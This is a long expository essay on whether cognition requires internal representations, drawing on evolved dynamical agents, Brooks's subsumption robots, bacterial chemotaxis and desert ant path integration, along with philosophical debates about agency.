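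Beer describes the agent's mistakes in the same way. When it avoids a circle, its neural activity is mistimed relative to the object, like a juggler's badly timed throw. The mistake doesn't require anything inside the agent to be false. Hutto and Myin could say something similar about the frog's wasted snap, but Beer knows every connection in the circuit and can show where the timing went wrong.

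In Beer's argument, the agent does more than respond to its current surroundings. The same view can lead to different movements depending on the state of its neurons, which in turn depends on what the agent has sensed before. Beer thinks this requires only internal state. Many physical systems have internal states, and few people would call all of those states representations. He warns that if "representation" came to mean any internal state that correlates with something outside, the claim that minds use representations would lose its empirical force.

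Pinedo and Noble, who sympathise with Beer's rejection of representations, urged him to draw more radical conclusions from the agent. But the study has limits that call for more caution. Beer analysed only the best agent, and says that nobody had yet studied whether other successful agents work the same way. He also based his verdict on inspecting what the interneurons did, without a separate test designed to detect a representation. He sees some truth in a further objection, that the object stays in view throughout, so the agent has little need to represent it.

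### Making the task hungrier

Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, took up this last objection with Beer's own method. He evolved agents for simple categorisation tasks, then looked for representations among their internal states. He used the definition that van Gelder, Bechtel and Beer all discuss, counting an internal state as a representation if it *stood in* for something.

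In the first experiment he found none. But agents with no internal states at all could also perform well on the task, so the result is weak evidence about whether cognition needs representations. Such agents have nothing inside that could represent anything, so their success shows only that the task can be solved from the current input. Beer's agent did rely on its internal state, but an agent may use more machinery than its task requires.

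Mirolli then made the task more "representationally hungry" with a simple change. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had used a similar phrase for problems that require an agent to deal with absent things, as in long-range planning. This time the agents' internal states did qualify as representations.

Mirolli studied evolved agents in both experiments and kept the same definition, so the difference came from the task. This weakens the case for using Beer's agent as evidence that dynamical systems in general do without representations. Similarly, the robot at the junction needed its memory only because it could no longer see the lamp.

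Beer and Paul Williams later evolved agents for a task of this kind. One object falls and disappears, and the agent must then catch or avoid a second object depending on whether it is larger or smaller than the first. By measuring how much information each neuron carried about the first object's size, they could trace where that information went after the object disappeared. An internal state that keeps this information and guides the agent's choice to catch or avoid the second object looks much more like a stand-in than anything Beer found in 2003.

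Mirolli's result doesn't refute Beer's claim about the original agent, and it depends on accepting that standing in for something is sufficient for representing it. Mirolli's agents might fail a stricter standard, such as being able to use the state offline and detect a mismatch with its target. But Beer and Mirolli agree that the way to settle the question is to examine how particular agents work, and the answer then varies between agents.

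### One system, two descriptions

A system that can be described dynamically may still have representations. By Beer's definition, even a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a dynamical system, because it has states and a rule for moving between them. Van Gelder and Robert Port, in a passage Bechtel quotes, allow that the states and attractors of a dynamical system may be representations. They say their models are distinctive because the rules apply to numerical states, whereas the rules of a computational model apply to the representations themselves.

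Bechtel takes this as a sign that the two approaches can work together. Researchers already disagree about the *format* of representations, for example whether they are more like sentences or pictures, and a path through a space of neural states may be another format. He thinks dynamical models bear on this question but don't remove the need for stand-ins. Zednik (2011) similarly argues that some dynamical explanations, including Beer's analysis of the catching agent, describe mechanisms and so may be compatible with a search for representations.

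A 2007 experiment by Beer, Phattanasri and Chiel illustrates how one system can be described in two ways. They evolved agents that had to learn which of two smells predicted edible food, and to relearn it whenever the relation was reversed. The simplest successful agents had three neurons. When the researchers recorded the neurons' states after each smell and each reward or punishment, the states fell into distinct clusters. The moves between clusters formed a finite state machine, much like the counter in the tiger puzzle. This machine switched between two cycles depending on which smell currently meant food. The researchers stressed that it only summarised how the circuit normally operated. The circuit's equations also cover what happens between the clusters and under unusual inputs, but the machine makes it much easier to see how the agent solves the problem.

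Keijzer (2002), in *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition*, thinks this kind of reconciliation is too easy. He argues that cognitive science introduced representations as internal models, in Craik's sense, to explain how an agent reaches its goals when its senses don't give it enough information. States that merely vary with the surroundings don't explain this, and he would give them another name. By that standard, Bechtel has shown that the governor's arms carry information about speed, but not that they represent it. Symons (2001), in *Explanation, Representation and the Dynamical Hypothesis*, holds that psychology can't do without talk of representations, but that this doesn't require us to find them in the brain.

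So part of the dispute, at least over the governor, is about the word "representation". Bechtel and van Gelder agree on how every part of the governor moves, and they would agree on what happens if someone bends the arms. With more complicated agents there is more to discover, such as whether anything inside them keeps track of absent things.

Keijzer's example of a traditional representation is as mechanical as Watt's governor. It is a small robot, built by Christopher Longuet-Higgins, that drives around on a table and rings a bell when it reaches the edge, though it has no edge sensor. As it moves, its main wheels drive two smaller wheels, which shift a piece of sandpaper under its base. The sandpaper has the same shape as the table, and the small wheels' position on it always matches the robot's position on the table. When a small wheel hits a ridge at the sandpaper's border, it closes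 a circuit that rings the bell.

Equations for these wheels could predict when the bell will ring without mentioning a map. They could also predict that the robot will drive off a smaller table without the bell ringing. But to prevent the fall, an engineer would have to know that the paper serves as a model of the table, and would cut a new sheet to fit the smaller table.

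## Brooks's robots: using the world in place of a model

The robot with the sandpaper needs a model of its table only because it has no edge sensor. With a sensor pointing down at the table top, it could ring its bell at the edge of any table, and nobody would have to cut a new sheet. The roboticist Rodney Brooks tried to build whole robots on this principle. His *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) reports a series of mobile robots that operated without supervision in ordinary offices.

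Most robots of the time sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, used the model to plan, and then acted. Brooks instead divided the work by activity, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering, and connected each activity directly to the sensors and motors. He called this design the subsumption architecture.

### Layers that override one another

Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, describes one of these robots, Allen, which had three layers.

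| Layer | What it responds to | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoid | sonar echoes from nearby objects | moves away from them |
| 2. Wander | nothing in particular | moves around |
| 3. Explore | places far from the robot | heads towards one of them |

In the bottom layer, each echo counts as a force pushing the robot away from whatever reflected the sound. If a chair is ahead and to the left, the combined push is backwards and to the right. A robot with only this layer would stand still in an empty space and move away when someone approached.

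Each layer consists of small finite state machines with timers, connected by wires. The machines can send each other signals but can't share their internal states. A new layer can change the robot's behaviour by suppressing the signals going into an existing machine or inhibiting those coming out. The exploring layer, for instance, can replace a heading from the wandering layer with its own. A higher layer takes effect only when the one below it is not busy, so Allen still swerves around a chair on its way across a room, and the exploring layer needs no information about chairs.

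Another of Brooks's robots, Herbert, collected drinks cans. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, a critique that appeared in the same journal volume as Brooks's paper, suggests how such a robot could tell when to reach. The hand moves as soon as the camera picture stops flowing past and contains a streak of red. With two further rules added for illustration, the whole job might look like this:

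| What the robot senses | What it does | What a planner might store instead |
|---|---|---|
| no red | wanders | "step 1: find a can" |
| red, in a moving picture | drives towards the red | "step 2: approach the can" |
| red, in a still picture | moves its hand | "step 3: reach for the can" |

A separate layer stops the robot before it hits the table. The hand starts reaching when the camera image stops moving, so this layer doesn't have to signal that the robot has arrived. A planner would need a record of which step it had reached, but this robot can select its next step from the current image. If someone takes the can away during the approach, the robot no longer detects red and goes back to wandering. Because it finds the can by looking for red, it will also reach for a red shoe.

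These rules meet the condition from the example of the robot at the junction. If we count the robot's position and speed as part of the present situation, the same situation always leads to the same action. In effect, Brooks looked for designs that could work by choosing each action from the present situation alone.

### What the layers pass to each other

Brooks stated his thesis in 1990 as "the world is its own best model" (quoted in Müller). A robot that can look again does not need to store a description of what it saw, and does not risk acting on an outdated one.

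Brooks admitted that the layers still send signals to each other, but wrote in 1991 that one could say at most that "one number is passed from a process to another". He denied that these numbers were representations, even implicit ones, because they involved no variables, rules or choices. Elsewhere he allowed that a robot could have partial models of the world, and said his thesis was about "explicit manipulable internal representations". According to *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he also remarked that people often criticised his paper for "advocating absolutely no representation".

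Brooks's reasons exclude symbols in a formal language, but not representations in the broader sense used here. Allen's sonar signals guide its movements because they vary with the positions of objects. If a soft curtain absorbs the sound, no echo returns and the robot drives into the curtain. As with the frog's snap at a pellet, we could call the missing echo a false report of empty space, or just say that the robot bumped into something.

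Müller concludes that Brooks's robots have as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that Brooks was really rejecting central control. The robots have no central part that gathers all the information and decides what to do. Müller's best evidence is a later robot, Toto, which built a graph of its surroundings as it wandered. Brooks himself said that Toto had a map and a sense of where it was on the map, although the architecture had no central place to store a map.

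Toto shows that a robot can have a map without a central controller, but the signals in such a robot aren't necessarily all representations. An engineer could read distances off Allen's wires whether or not the signals represented anything to Allen. Müller himself distinguishes carrying information from representing. His example is a "Weather Rock" outside an Australian club, which is wet when it rains and swings when it is windy.

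### Coke cans and coffee cups

Kirsh thinks the important question is about concepts. If a signal counted as a representation whenever it varied with something outside the robot, he says, Brooks's robots would be full of representations and there would be little to argue about. Having a concept requires more. An agent with the concept "red" can recognise what red things have in common, combine the concept with others it has, and consider possibilities, such as that the paint might have been red.

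David Kirsh takes Brooks to claim that perhaps 97% of human activity needs no concepts, and he grants that perception can do a surprising amount. In a jigsaw puzzle, the shapes of the pieces determine whether they fit, and one correct placement never blocks another, so a player who looks for the right corners doesn't need to think ahead. Similarly, a robot might recognise doors by two opposite corners, as long as it stays upright and the type of door doesn't change.

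Using the world in place of a model works less well when the relevant facts are out of view. Someone making tea has to provide enough cups for the guests, and as she loads the tray she has to allow for what still has to go on it and for the walk to the parlour. Similarly, if you hear that a friend has broken his legs, you expect to see him on crutches, so you can recognise him from a distance. What you heard earlier changes how you interpret the same sight.

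Kirsh's example about learning is closer to the can collector. A hand controller that responds to a red streak and a shiny circular surface is of little use for picking up a coffee cup. Engineers could add a layer for cups and another for fly swatters, but they would have to design each one themselves. A system that represents an object's centre of mass and the places where fingers could oppose each other can treat cans and cups alike. Kirsh doesn't count these representations as concepts, because they matter only for grasping. He accepts that a table linking shapes to grasps might work, but it would be enormous because a good grasp also depends on weight, hardness and smoothness.

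Much of this argument has the form "it is hard to see how else a robot could do it", which is weaker than showing that there is no other way. Kirsh also acknowledges relying on intuition when he disputes Brooks's view that retrieving and reasoning with organised memories takes too long for most actions. His evidence is that people choose between dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds as they speak. This shows that conceptual processing can be fast, but not how much of our other behaviour uses it. He ends by predicting that any plausible household robot will have to rely on symbolic representations at least sometimes.

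### Absent things and varied things

In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made the objection more precise. They accepted that robots like Brooks's worked without representations but denied that this result would generalise. Facchin quotes them in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* as saying that the tasks were "just not sufficiently 'representation-hungry'", because in each one a signal in the surroundings could guide the robot. They named two kinds of task that lack such a signal.

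Some tasks concern things that are absent or merely possible. A macaque avoids fighting a rival it has seen grooming a high-ranking female, who may come to the rival's aid. It keeps avoiding such fights long after the grooming has stopped.

Other tasks require an agent to treat physically varied things alike. Clark and Toribio call this dealing with the abstract. Facchin's example is recognising the pope's belongings. The ring, robes and staff all reflect light, but they look nothing like each other, and no signal marks them as the pope's.

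This second claim is about coarse-graining. The agent has to respond in the same way to states w₁, w₂ and w₃, although the sensor readings b(w₁), b(w₂) and b(w₃) have little in common. A thermostat also treats many states alike, but its "cold" states lie next to each other on one scale, so a bending strip can group them. No single physical quantity groups the pope's belongings, so the agent has to group them itself, in the step h from readings to internal states. Clark and Toribio think it does this by "subsuming a variety of superficially very different inputs under some common rubric" and basing its further processing on the resulting inner state.

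Connecting each input separately to each response could produce the same behaviour, but it would be wasteful. Suppose Masha can recognise 20 dairy dishes, and whether a dish is dairy affects five things she does. She would need 20 × 5 = 100 direct connections, but only 20 + 5 = 25 if every dish first led to a single "dairy" state. Learning about a new dish would then add one connection instead of five. This gives us some reason to expect a common inner state, even though the behaviour doesn't require one.

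Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin, whose reply Schlosser discusses, accept that many different stimuli may lead to one neural state, but deny that this makes the state a representation. William Ramsey's example of a car engine supports them. Different positions of the pedals and the cruise control can make the spark plugs fire at the same rate, and that rate affects what the car does next, but it would be odd to say that the spark plugs have a concept of these positions. A many-to-one mapping is therefore not enough, and Clark and Toribio's argument also requires the inner state to have content.

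Facchin also argues that an agent can sometimes group varied inputs without any intermediate state. In 1988, Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained networks to tell mines from rocks by their sonar echoes, though no obvious feature of the echoes separates the two. A network whose inputs connected directly to its outputs could do this with high accuracy. Philosophers usually look for a network's representations in the activity of its middle layers, and this network had no middle layers. Facchin adds that its connections aren't representations either, because they stay fixed while the network runs and each contributes to classifying many different things.

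Some groups are harder to pick out. For example, a hall light with two switches might need to be on when exactly one switch is up. A single-step network would multiply the switch positions x and y (1 for up, 0 for down) by fixed weights u and v, and turn the light on if the total exceeds a threshold t. For either switch alone to turn the light on, u and v must each exceed t. For the light to be off when both switches are down, t must be at least 0. Together these conditions make u + v greater than t, so the light is also on when both switches are up. The network needs an intermediate step to get this right. How much an agent can do without such a step depends on how the group is spread across its sensor readings.

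### Signs on the way to the cathedral

Facchin questions the inference that if an absent thing sends no signal, the surroundings contain no information about it. He imagines Benedetta, who lands at Milan's Malpensa airport on her first visit to the city and wants to see the cathedral. She can't see it from the airport, and she has no mental map of the route. She follows signs to the train, reads the map in the underground station and asks people for directions. Her surroundings provide the information that, according to Clark and Toribio's argument, she would have to represent internally.

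Facchin thinks this is usually the case. Bartenders line up different glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make, so they don't have to remember the order. Many wasps leave a chemical mark where they have already been, and robots with no memory have solved T-mazes by using their position relative to the walls, as in the earlier case of external memory. He concludes that the challenge rests on the false presupposition that when a target is absent or abstract, the environment generally lacks the information too.

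He does not claim that Benedetta has no representations, and he says he does not need to explain how she understands the signs. In his view, those who believe in representations have to show that they are needed. He cites Morgan's canon, a rule in comparative psychology that he takes to require ruling out simpler explanations first. Macaques often signal dominance clearly enough for untrained people to notice, so a macaque might learn by simple association which companions go with which dominant individuals.

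This weakens the idea that absent targets alone call for representations, but it doesn't fully answer the challenge. Clark and Toribio aimed it at people who say that *no* cognition involves representations, and one exception would prove them wrong. Facchin mentions dreaming, in which a person plausibly gathers no information from her surroundings, and sets it aside as exceptional. Even Benedetta doesn't get everything from her surroundings, since the airport also has signs to the toilets and to trains for other places, and no sign indicates that she is going to the cathedral.

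Facchin's second argument uses his opponents' own assumptions. Many theories of vision start from the fact that an image on the retina is ambiguous. A sphere produces the same image as one twice as large and twice as far away. Theories of movement assume that signals from the body arrive too late to guide fast actions. If so, ordinary seeing involves dealing with the abstract and ordinary movement with the absent. Both would then be representation-hungry tasks, and the robots that Clark and Toribio said worked without representations would already have been solving them.

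The argument works against someone who accepts both those theories and Clark and Toribio's concession. That person could avoid its conclusion by withdrawing the concession and saying that any robot able to cope with ambiguous inputs has simple representations. Müller's account of Allen and Toto tends toward this view.

### A plan has to last

Schlosser grants, for the sake of argument, that one can explain thought about absent or abstract things without representations. Degenaar and Myin suggest, for example, that imagining something means re-enacting and rearranging past perceptions, and that perception itself needs no representations. Schlosser argues that this would still leave planning unexplained. Imagining a beach happens at one time, whereas a plan made now has to guide action months later and become more specific in between.

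He considers several replacements for a represented plan, besides the habits and dispositions in his holiday example:

- *Re-enactment.* The traveller might relive her original decision whenever she acts on it. But someone who gets up early to catch a plane doesn't have to go through her reasons for travelling again.
- *Internalised social skills.* Children learn to count on their fingers and later count in their heads, so planning might also begin as a shared practice. Schlosser replies that taking part in such practices seems to require planning already. Once someone has internalised a skill, it must also be some state inside her, and we still have to say what kind.
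- *Attractors.* A plan might be a stable pattern in a dynamical system. If the pattern belongs to the person and her surroundings together, it won't survive all the changes before the journey. If it belongs to her alone and has parts for goals and sub-goals, Schlosser thinks it just is a representation.

An opponent could draw on Facchin's examples and suggest that the traveller keep her plan in a diary. An entry that reads "April, beach" would survive changes in her surroundings just as well as a brain state would. However, the entry is itself a representation, though few opponents of representation would object to a public one. She would also have to open the diary, understand the entry and use it to choose flights.

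Schlosser stresses the time between decision and action, but time alone doesn't seem to make planning hard to explain. The robot at the junction kept one bit of information from the lamp until the turn, and a lever could have done the same. Planning a holiday is different from anything a lever does, because the plan starts out vague and the traveller fills it in, choosing a country, then dates, then a flight. The argument is strongest for plans with this kind of structure, and weaker for a simple intention that only has to wait.

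A full record of what the traveller has seen and done might still predict which flight she books, so representation-hungry tasks challenge the explanatory claim but not the modelling claim.

### Household robots that gained maps

Brooks later co-founded iRobot, which launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. The first models built no map. They spiralled, followed walls and changed direction when they bumped into things, which kept floors reasonably clean. In 2015 the company added a model that used a camera to build a map as it cleaned, and later models let their owners send them to a particular room.

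Kirsh had in mind a household robot that would make a midnight snack, and would have to balance taste, appearance and diet when it opened the fridge. A vacuum cleaner such as the early Roomba doesn't test that claim, though it is a problem for his prediction if any machine that does housework counts as a household robot. It is also debatable whether a map of grid squares is symbolic in his sense, which requires parts that the robot can combine and manipulate. A label such as "kitchen" comes closer, since an owner can combine it with other instructions, such as a day of the week.

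The maps do fit Clark and Toribio's view fairly well. A robot that starts in the hall and has to clean the kitchen is dealing with a place it can't currently sense. But the first advantage of a map was efficiency, because a robot without one passes over some patches many times and may miss others. That makes a map a good solution without making it the only one. Engineers could instead have put a beacon in every room, which would have been closer to Facchin's signs. The change also tells us nothing about whether the earlier robots had representations, or whether insects do. (A recent theorem about agents that can reach many different goals, which a later case examines, offers a more general argument against Brooks.)

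Robots that build maps can still use Brooks's design. Müller describes a vacuum cleaner by Peter Wallis that acts when a sensor reading crosses a preset limit, while a separate module builds a grid map of the room. A Roomba with a map still has a bumper, so it can turn away from a chair that someone moved after the robot made the map.

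## Swimming bacteria and homing ants: agency in simple organisms

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* searches for food much as the first Roombas cleaned floors, by repeatedly setting off in a new direction. It has six to eight flagella, which are rigid, corkscrew-shaped filaments that it rotates. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell in a fairly straight "run". When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell "tumbles" and ends up pointing in a new direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, the average run lasts about a second and covers 0.035 millimetres, and the average tumble lasts a tenth of a second.

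A swimming bacterium can't steer towards food. It can only delay its next tumble while the concentration of food is rising, so runs towards food last longer than runs away from it. To detect the rise, it has to compare the present concentration with that of the recent past. Comparing the concentrations at its two ends wouldn't work, because a swimming cell meets more molecules in front than behind whichever way it is going.

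Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how far back this comparison goes. They tethered cells to a surface by a flagellum, so that the motor turned the cell's body instead of the flagellum, and exposed them to pulses, steps and gradual changes in concentration. The cells weighted the concentration over the past second positively and over the three seconds before it negatively, and responded to the difference.

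The table shows a simplified version, which gives every moment within a period the same weight.

| Concentration | Average, past second | Average, previous 3 seconds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| steady at 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| steady at 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| now 10, rising by 1 per second | 9.5 | 7.5 | +2 |
| now 10, falling by 1 per second | 10.5 | 12.5 | −2 |

According to *Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments*, only changes in concentration over the cell's memory time directly affect its tumble rate. A cell in a steady, rich solution therefore tumbles about as often as one in a steady, poor solution.

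In the last two rows, the present concentration is the same but the cell behaves differently, so something inside the cell must differ, as with the robot at the junction. The cell stores a chemical memory by adding methyl groups to its receptors or removing them, an adjustment that lags behind the concentration. Segall and colleagues tested mutants that could neither add nor remove these groups. The mutants weighted the past second roughly as normal cells do, but they made no short-term comparison and failed to adapt to small steps within 12 seconds.

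An external description can replace this internal state with the concentrations from the last four seconds. A much longer memory would probably not help the cell, because random collisions with water molecules can turn it by as much as 90° in ten seconds. Older readings are then a poor guide to its current direction.

The motor of a tethered cell responds to a rise in concentration even though the cell stays in place. The receptors and their methyl groups explain this response, so we don't need to call it a false report of progress.

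### Acting without representing

The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks that some very simple organisms act even though they represent nothing. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, quotes his account of primitive action as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism", which must come from the organism's central capacities and not purely from a subsystem. Burge's examples include the swimming and eating of paramecia and amoebae. A paramecium acts when it turns its gullet toward food, but not when proteins pass through its membrane. Burge doesn't normally count human coughs and shivers as actions either, because he regards them as reflexes of peripheral systems.

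Harry Frankfurt made a similar argument in 1978 by comparing a spider that is walking with one whose legs a boy moves by pulling strings. The legs may move in the same pattern, but the spider moves them only in the first case. We can draw this distinction without crediting the spider with intentions or reasons, so Frankfurt concluded that a theory of action can't rest on concepts that don't apply to spiders. A bacterium that swims towards food differs in a similar way from one that drifts there on a current.

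Frankfurt's argument shows that we can tell action from mere movement without mentioning representations, but not that spiders lack representations, or how simple an organism can be before the distinction no longer applies.

Pollon objects that Burge never explains what the central capacities of a single cell are. In larger animals, Burge points to the central nervous system. The nearest counterpart in a paramecium is its nucleus, but the nucleus helps to regulate almost everything the cell does, so all of the cell's behaviour would count as action. *E. coli* has no nucleus. Pollon proposes that a basic agent moves itself towards the best overall place in its environment, given several features that often compete. His examples are a single-celled alga and a water flea, and his definition leaves open whether they represent anything.

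For Burge, representation begins with perception, and perception begins with perceptual constancies. These are capacities to represent something as the same despite large changes in sensory stimulation. A plate seen at an angle produces an ellipse on the retina, but we still see it as round. According to the review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge considers constancies certainly sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary.

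A perceptual constancy is a coarse-graining, since it maps many patterns of stimulation to one perceived shape, but so is a thermostat's contact. Burge's further test is whether a science of the system needs states that can be accurate or inaccurate to explain what it does. We can describe a thermostat or a plant as if it had such states, but he thinks this adds nothing to the explanation. The same seems true of *E. coli*, whose behaviour we can explain from the molecules that reach its surface.

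Burge also rejects defining error as a failure of biological function. A predator detector that goes off too often gives false alarms, but these might benefit the animal by making it stronger and more agile. His boundary remains controversial, and *Burge on perception and sensation* (2016) argues that he has not secured it.

### Self-maintenance or modelling

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a definition of agency in 2009 that does not mention representations. They belong to the enactive tradition, which traces minds back to the way living things keep themselves going. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, summarise their three conditions, which *E. coli* illustrates well:

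- *Individuality.* The system establishes its own boundary with its surroundings. The bacterium builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water.
- *Asymmetry.* The system is a source of activity and does not only undergo what happens to it. The bacterium spends energy on turning its flagella.
- *Normativity.* The system regulates its activity by norms, so that it can succeed or fail. A bacterium that keeps swimming away from food will starve.

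A thermostat fails the first condition because someone else made and repairs it. It arguably fails the third too, since its owner chose the 20 °C norm and the device will last just as long in a cold room. Beer's catching agent has the same problem, because the experimenter's scoring rule set its standard of success.

Barzegar and colleagues think that this definition still relies on notions that a minimal account should avoid. They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings to prepare for further interaction. Agents become more complex as their models do. At the lowest level, the system only has to sort its inputs into categories. At successively higher levels, agents have feedback between their models, take stored patterns into account, and simulate situations that have not happened.

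Both definitions include *E. coli*, which sorts changes in concentration into better and worse and uses the result to time its next tumble. They include it for different reasons, though, and differ on other cases. Barzegar and colleagues allow that a system of four electrons could have enough structure to model its environment, and that in principle even one electron might. They also accept that whether a system qualifies depends on how we describe it, so an atom can qualify when described as a collection of particles but not as a single unit.

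This makes the proposal weaker than it first sounds. If sorting inputs into categories counts as modelling, even the thermostat has a model. Craik's small-scale model was supposed to let an organism try out actions before taking them, and nothing in *E. coli* does that. Someone could therefore accept that modelling is the mark of agency and still deny that bacteria have representations in any demanding sense.

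In *Natural Agency* (2017), Fulda considers bacteria too adaptive to be automata, but says they lack the open-ended response to reasons that cognition requires. Djedovic explains the further step to cognition in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation* (2020). A simple agent responds to what its conditions offer, whereas a cognitive agent can act on how it takes the world to be, even when it is mistaken.

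Some critics doubt that calling a bacterium an agent adds anything. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) reports that James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne call biological agency "a concept without a research program". They argue that the term either renames something biologists already study or refers to a vague power that explains nothing. The biologist Sonia Sultan replies that agency, as she uses the term, is a physical capacity of organisms, and that biologists can test whether it is widespread.

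The critics are partly right about *E. coli*, since we can predict its path from the details of its runs and tumbles without calling it an agent. Calling it one may still help distinguish what the cell does from what happens to it, a distinction Frankfurt drew for the spider.

### A running total of the way home

An animal that only follows signals has no reliable way back to a place it can't sense. *The Map's Design*, a review of how navigation evolved, suggests that the simplest solution is to add a sense of heading and distance travelled. The Saharan desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* has both. It wanders over flat ground that often has no landmarks until it finds food, then runs back to its nest in a nearly straight line.

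The ant does this by path integration, which means keeping a running total of its movements. Write h for the home vector, the straight line from the ant to its nest, and d for the latest movement. Then

h(new) = h(old) − d

Suppose an ant walks 30 m east and then 40 m north. The pairs of numbers below give metres east and north, so a negative number means west or south.

| Stage | Position relative to nest | Home vector | Way home |
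|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the nest | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | none |
| Has walked 30 m east | (30, 0) | (−30, 0) | 30 m west |
| Has then walked 40 m north | (30, 40) | (−30, −40) | 50 m, 37° west of south |
| Has run 20 m towards home | (18, 24) | (−18, −24) | 30 m, 37° west of south |

The distance of 50 m comes from Pythagoras' theorem, √(30² + 40²). The ant has walked 70 m and returns along a line it has never travelled. Its home vector would have been the same if it had gone north first and then east, so two numbers can replace a record of the whole route.

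Path integration requires a compass and an odometer. *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* describes a compass that uses the sun's position and the polarization of light from the sky. The odometer adds up the ant's strides.

An observer who could see the whole desert might not notice any of this, because the rule "once you have food, run towards the nest" maps the ant's present position to a direction and fits every normal trip. The rule fails when an experimenter catches an ant at the food and releases it elsewhere on bare ground. The ant then runs in the direction, and for about the distance, that would have taken it home from where it was caught. Then it starts to search, although the nest may be far away. The ant's present surroundings don't indicate the direction it ran, so it must have carried that information with it.

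Channels make it easier to measure how far an ant runs. Sommer and Wehner (2003), in *The ant's estimation of distance travelled*, trained ants to run along straight channels between a nest and a feeder, then caught them for testing. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf used a similar method, with a feeder 10 m from the nest, to find out whether ants measure distance by their steps. They caught ants at the feeder, glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts, and cut other ants' legs shorter. Then they released the ants in a parallel channel and recorded where each one stopped running straight and began to search. They later tested ants that had also walked from the nest to the feeder on altered legs. Each group contained 25 ants.

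| Legs on the way out | Legs on the way back | Median distance before searching |
|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 10.20 m |
| normal | stilts | 15.30 m |
| normal | stumps | 5.75 m |
| stilts | stilts | 10.55 m |
| stumps | stumps | 10.25 m |

If an ant gets home by repeating the number of strides it took on the way out, it should walk too far if its legs are lengthened before the return trip and stop short if they are shortened. Ants made both errors, but not when their legs were the same length in both directions.

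The size of the error fits a fixed stride count less well. In separate recordings, the average stride was 13.0 mm on normal legs, 14.8 mm on stilts and 8.6 mm on stumps. A run of 10.20 m takes about 785 normal strides, which would cover about 11.6 m on stilts and 6.7 m on stumps. The ants on stilts went much further than 11.6 m. The researchers attributed the gap to the weight of the bristles and glue, which slowed the ants and shortened their strides. Correcting for speed raised the researchers' own prediction to 14.25 m, which did not differ significantly from the result, but they had to assume how fast the ants would have run without the added weight. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than the idea of a fixed count.

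In a later talk abstract from The Company of Biologists, Wittlinger reports that the ants also gauge distance by optic flow, the apparent movement of their surroundings as they walk.

The experiment also shows that an external description of the ant has to record what the ant sensed, including its strides, and not just how many metres it walked. The ants had all walked 10 m to the feeder, so the distance they walked can't explain why they ran such different distances back, but what they sensed can.

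### Is the home vector about the nest?

The home vector meets the usual minimal conditions for a representation more clearly than anything in *E. coli* does. It stands in for the direction and distance of a nest that the ant can't sense, it guides the run home, and it can be wrong. It also seems to meet Djedovic's condition for cognition, since a displaced ant heads for where the nest would be if the ant hadn't been moved, rather than where it is.

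The ant's running total also meets most of Lee and Calder's conditions for a structural representation. Its length and direction correspond to those of the real line home, and the ant uses that correspondence when it can't sense the nest. It is less clear whether the ant can detect a mismatch. It starts to search when the running total reaches zero and there is no nest, but this may be just the next step in its routine.

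The psychologist Charles Gallistel draws an even stronger conclusion from path integration. He argues that to add each new movement to a total, a brain needs a memory it can write to and read from, as a computer does. One can reject this and still accept that the ant represents the way home. A network of neurons could hold the vector as a pattern of activity across cells that each correspond to a compass direction, and update the pattern as the ant walks.

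It is less clear whether the ant meets Burge's criterion. Its odometer does something like a constancy. Stride length varies with walking speed and load, and the odometer allows for this, so different numbers of steps can lead to the same estimate of distance. It evidently doesn't correct for the length added by pig bristles. But all of this may involve only signals about the ant's own legs and the light from the sky. According to the review of Burge's book, he also holds that an accurate perception must be caused by the thing perceived. A nest 50 m away isn't affecting the ant's senses, so the home vector is not a perception of the nest. It might be a memory that builds on perceptions, but a defender of Burge could equally treat it as a non-representational record of the ant's movements.

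Opponents of representation could reply, as they could about the robot's memory, that a purely mechanical record might do the same job. The ant's record does more than a lever's, because it combines any number of turns into a direction the ant has never taken, but a complicated enough arrangement of springs might do that too.

As with the frog, the ant's internal state can be interpreted as having different contents. An ant on stilts may take roughly the right number of strides and still overshoot the nest. Its internal state may be correct if it means "so many strides", but is wrong if it means "10 m to the nest". The second reading better explains why the ability is useful, since an ant in the desert needs to reach its nest.

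### Shortcuts without a map

A home vector relates the ant to only one place. A cognitive map would represent where many places lie relative to each other, and researchers have long taken an animal's use of new shortcuts as a sign that it has one. *Navigating space and the developing mind* traces this idea to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who interpreted the shortcuts of rodents in his experiments as evidence of a map. The paper notes that the shortcuts did not strictly prove that the rodents had one.

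Path integration shows why. Suppose that an insect has stored the position of feeder A, 30 m east of the nest, and of feeder B, 40 m north of it. It is at A and now needs what B offers. Subtracting its present position from the stored position of B gives

(0, 40) − (30, 0) = (−30, 40)

This is a 50 m line to the north-west that the insect has never travelled. To find it, the insect needed a running total and one stored vector, but no record of how A and B are related.

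In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) built an artificial neural network that combines path integration with a bank of separate landmark memories. A motivation network and inhibition between the memories determine which memory is active, and the network never combines the memories into an overall layout. An agent with this network still behaves in ways that people had attributed to a map, including some observed in honeybees. This supports the claim that such behaviour doesn't require a map, though bees might still have one.

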